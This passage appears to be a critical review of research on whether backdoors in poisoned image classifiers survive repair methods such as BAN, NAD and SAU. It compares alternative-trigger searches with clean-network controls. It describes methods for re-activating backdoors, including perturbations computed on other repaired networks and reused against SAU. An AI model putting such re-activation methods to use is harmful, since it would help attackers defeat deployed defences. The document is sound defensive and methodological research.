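For example, if there were only two activations, with averages of (1, 2) for clean images and (4, 6) for triggered ones, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, would give the direction (0.6, 0.8).

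To check that this direction matters, they moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it in a network with a patch backdoor. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

Their search then looks for a perturbed image x′ that maximises

−ℓ(f(x′), y_t) + β φ(x′)·d

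The first term rewards a high probability for the target class y_t. The second rewards activations φ(x′) that lie far along the backdoor direction, and β scales this term. The search starts from a clean image with a little random noise added and takes 200 gradient steps within an L-infinity budget. It requires the network's weights, and computing d requires the original trigger.

### Alternative triggers after repair

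The repair methods were NAD and *BAN* (2024). BAN adds adversarial noise to a network's neurons during fine-tuning. The theory is that this noise makes backdoor neurons push predictions towards the target class, while ordinary neurons just become less accurate. Two of BAN's designers also worked on the study by Abad and colleagues.

They applied each method to four CIFAR-10 networks, with a patch, warping, a blended cartoon and an input-aware trigger respectively. After BAN, the original triggers had an ASR of 8% to 21%, and the search succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, the figures were 7% to 10% and 63% to 85%. (An ASR of about 10% is what their clean networks gave, probably because the test included images of the target class.)

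Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived in both cases. A third repair, fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contain the original trigger, gave a similar result for most triggers.

However, the search computes a new perturbation for every image, so these perturbations are not triggers in the usual sense. An attacker with a conventional trigger can put the same sticker on any stop sign without knowing the network's weights. Abad and colleagues leave it to future work to search for a single perturbation that works on many images.

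Some earlier evidence for reusable alternative triggers comes from poisoned networks that nobody had repaired. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) computed adversarial images for a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier. A person then picked out colours or cropped regions from these to use as triggers. This produced several effective triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data.

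### Ordinary adversarial vulnerability

Networks without a backdoor also have adversarial examples. In their main experiments, Abad and colleagues allow changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 training budget, but their appendix gives 8/255 as the default. They do not state which budget they used for the networks repaired with BAN and NAD. None of these networks had been adversarially trained on images, so a targeted search might succeed at either budget even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely.

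The obvious control is to run the same search on networks trained only on clean data. Abad and colleagues trained such networks but report only that the original triggers do not work on them. This shows that the original triggers depend on poisoning, but not whether the alternative triggers do.

The backdoor direction d may not be specific enough to serve its purpose of ruling out ordinary adversarial examples. Triggered images end up in the target class, so their activations just before the final layer must differ from those of other images in a way that favours that class. Real images of the target class may differ in much the same way. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all activations that the final layer assigns to the target class, and a clean network has such a region too. Comparing d with the average activations of real target-class images would show how much of d is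 specific to the backdoor.

The direction also added little to the success rate. On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 32/255, ordinary PGD aimed at the target class succeeded on 93.6% to 100% of images, and the guided search on 92.4% to 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary PGD did slightly better for all four triggers. Abad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to reach it. The results are equally consistent with both searches finding ordinary adversarial examples.

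When they ran PGD without a target, the backdoor's target class was among the least common results. Niu and colleagues had found the opposite. The disagreement matters for repair methods that are not given the target class and rely on an untargeted search to expose the backdoor.

In another experiment, Abad and colleagues generated alternative triggers, fine-tuned the network on them with the correct labels, and searched again. For the patch on CIFAR-10, the new search succeeded on 97.24% of images at a budget of 8/255. They see this as evidence that a broad backdoor region remains. But a clean network might well have given the same result, because a network can learn to resist a fixed set of perturbations and still fail on new ones. Standard adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step for this reason.

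### A comparison with clean networks

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran a related search with the missing control. They kept the original trigger in the image and looked for one small perturbation, shared by all images, that makes the trigger work again. The L-infinity budget was 0.05, or about 13/255.

The CIFAR-10 results are averages over seven triggers, each in a separate network. SAU had reduced the original triggers' average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.09%, and the perturbation raised it to 91.48%. For I-BAU, the ASR rose from 6.80% to 84.77%, and for NAD from 29.04% to 97.16%. The table compares the average over six repair methods with the result of the same search on networks that were never poisoned.

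| Network and dataset | Never poisoned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

The repaired networks were more vulnerable in every case, which suggests that part of the backdoor remained. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 85% of images even when the network had no backdoor. Abad and colleagues used the same dataset and a similar network, and gave each image its own perturbation, which should make success easier, so their rates of 63% to 87% are weak evidence of a surviving backdoor. The 31-point difference on Tiny ImageNet is much stronger evidence, but it comes from a different search and different repair methods.

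The difference on CIFAR-10 nearly disappears when the attacker can only query the network and see its scores. Zhu and colleagues report average success rates of 59.9% for repaired networks and 57.0% for clean ones. Excluding Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven triggers untouched, lowers the average for repaired networks to 57.6%. For networks repaired with SAU, the rate was 43.2%, lower than for clean ones.

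An attacker may not need access to the repaired network. In another test, Zhu and colleagues computed the perturbation on networks repaired with other methods, then used it on networks repaired with SAU, where it succeeded on 80.55% of images. Whoever planted the backdoor could do the same with public repair methods. The test had no clean-network control, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the backdoor.

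Zhu and colleagues also measure what is left of a backdoor without searching for a new trigger. They find the neurons that respond most to the original trigger and compare their activations on triggered images across three networks. For each layer, they compute

(similarity of repaired to backdoored − similarity of clean to backdoored) / (1 − similarity of clean to backdoored)

and average over the layers. A score of 0 means that the repaired network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and 1 means that the repair changed nothing. If the similarity is 0.7 for the repaired network and 0.4 for the clean one, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

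SAU, I-BAU and FT-SAM had relatively low scores, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to training objectives that resemble adversarial training. A method that reinitialises the final layer scored much higher, although it had cut the average ASR of the original triggers to 2.40%. For most triggers, re-activation attacks were more successful on models with higher scores. Searching for harmful perturbations during repair therefore seems to remove more of the backdoor than cutting its connection to the output, even when both approaches leave the original trigger with the same low ASR.

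### The missing test of adversarial training

Abad and colleagues tested only repairs of finished networks, so their results do not apply directly to CAT or other adversarial training on poisoned data. A network trained that way should better resist a small L-infinity search, but Weng and colleagues' results show that such resistance would not prove it has no backdoor.

A fair test would train two networks with CAT, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, and run the same targeted search on both. The search would include patches and pixel shifts as well as L-infinity noise. A simpler check uses only the defended network and compares how easily the search reaches each class. If it reaches the backdoor's target class no more easily than the other classes, its success is not evidence of a backdoor.
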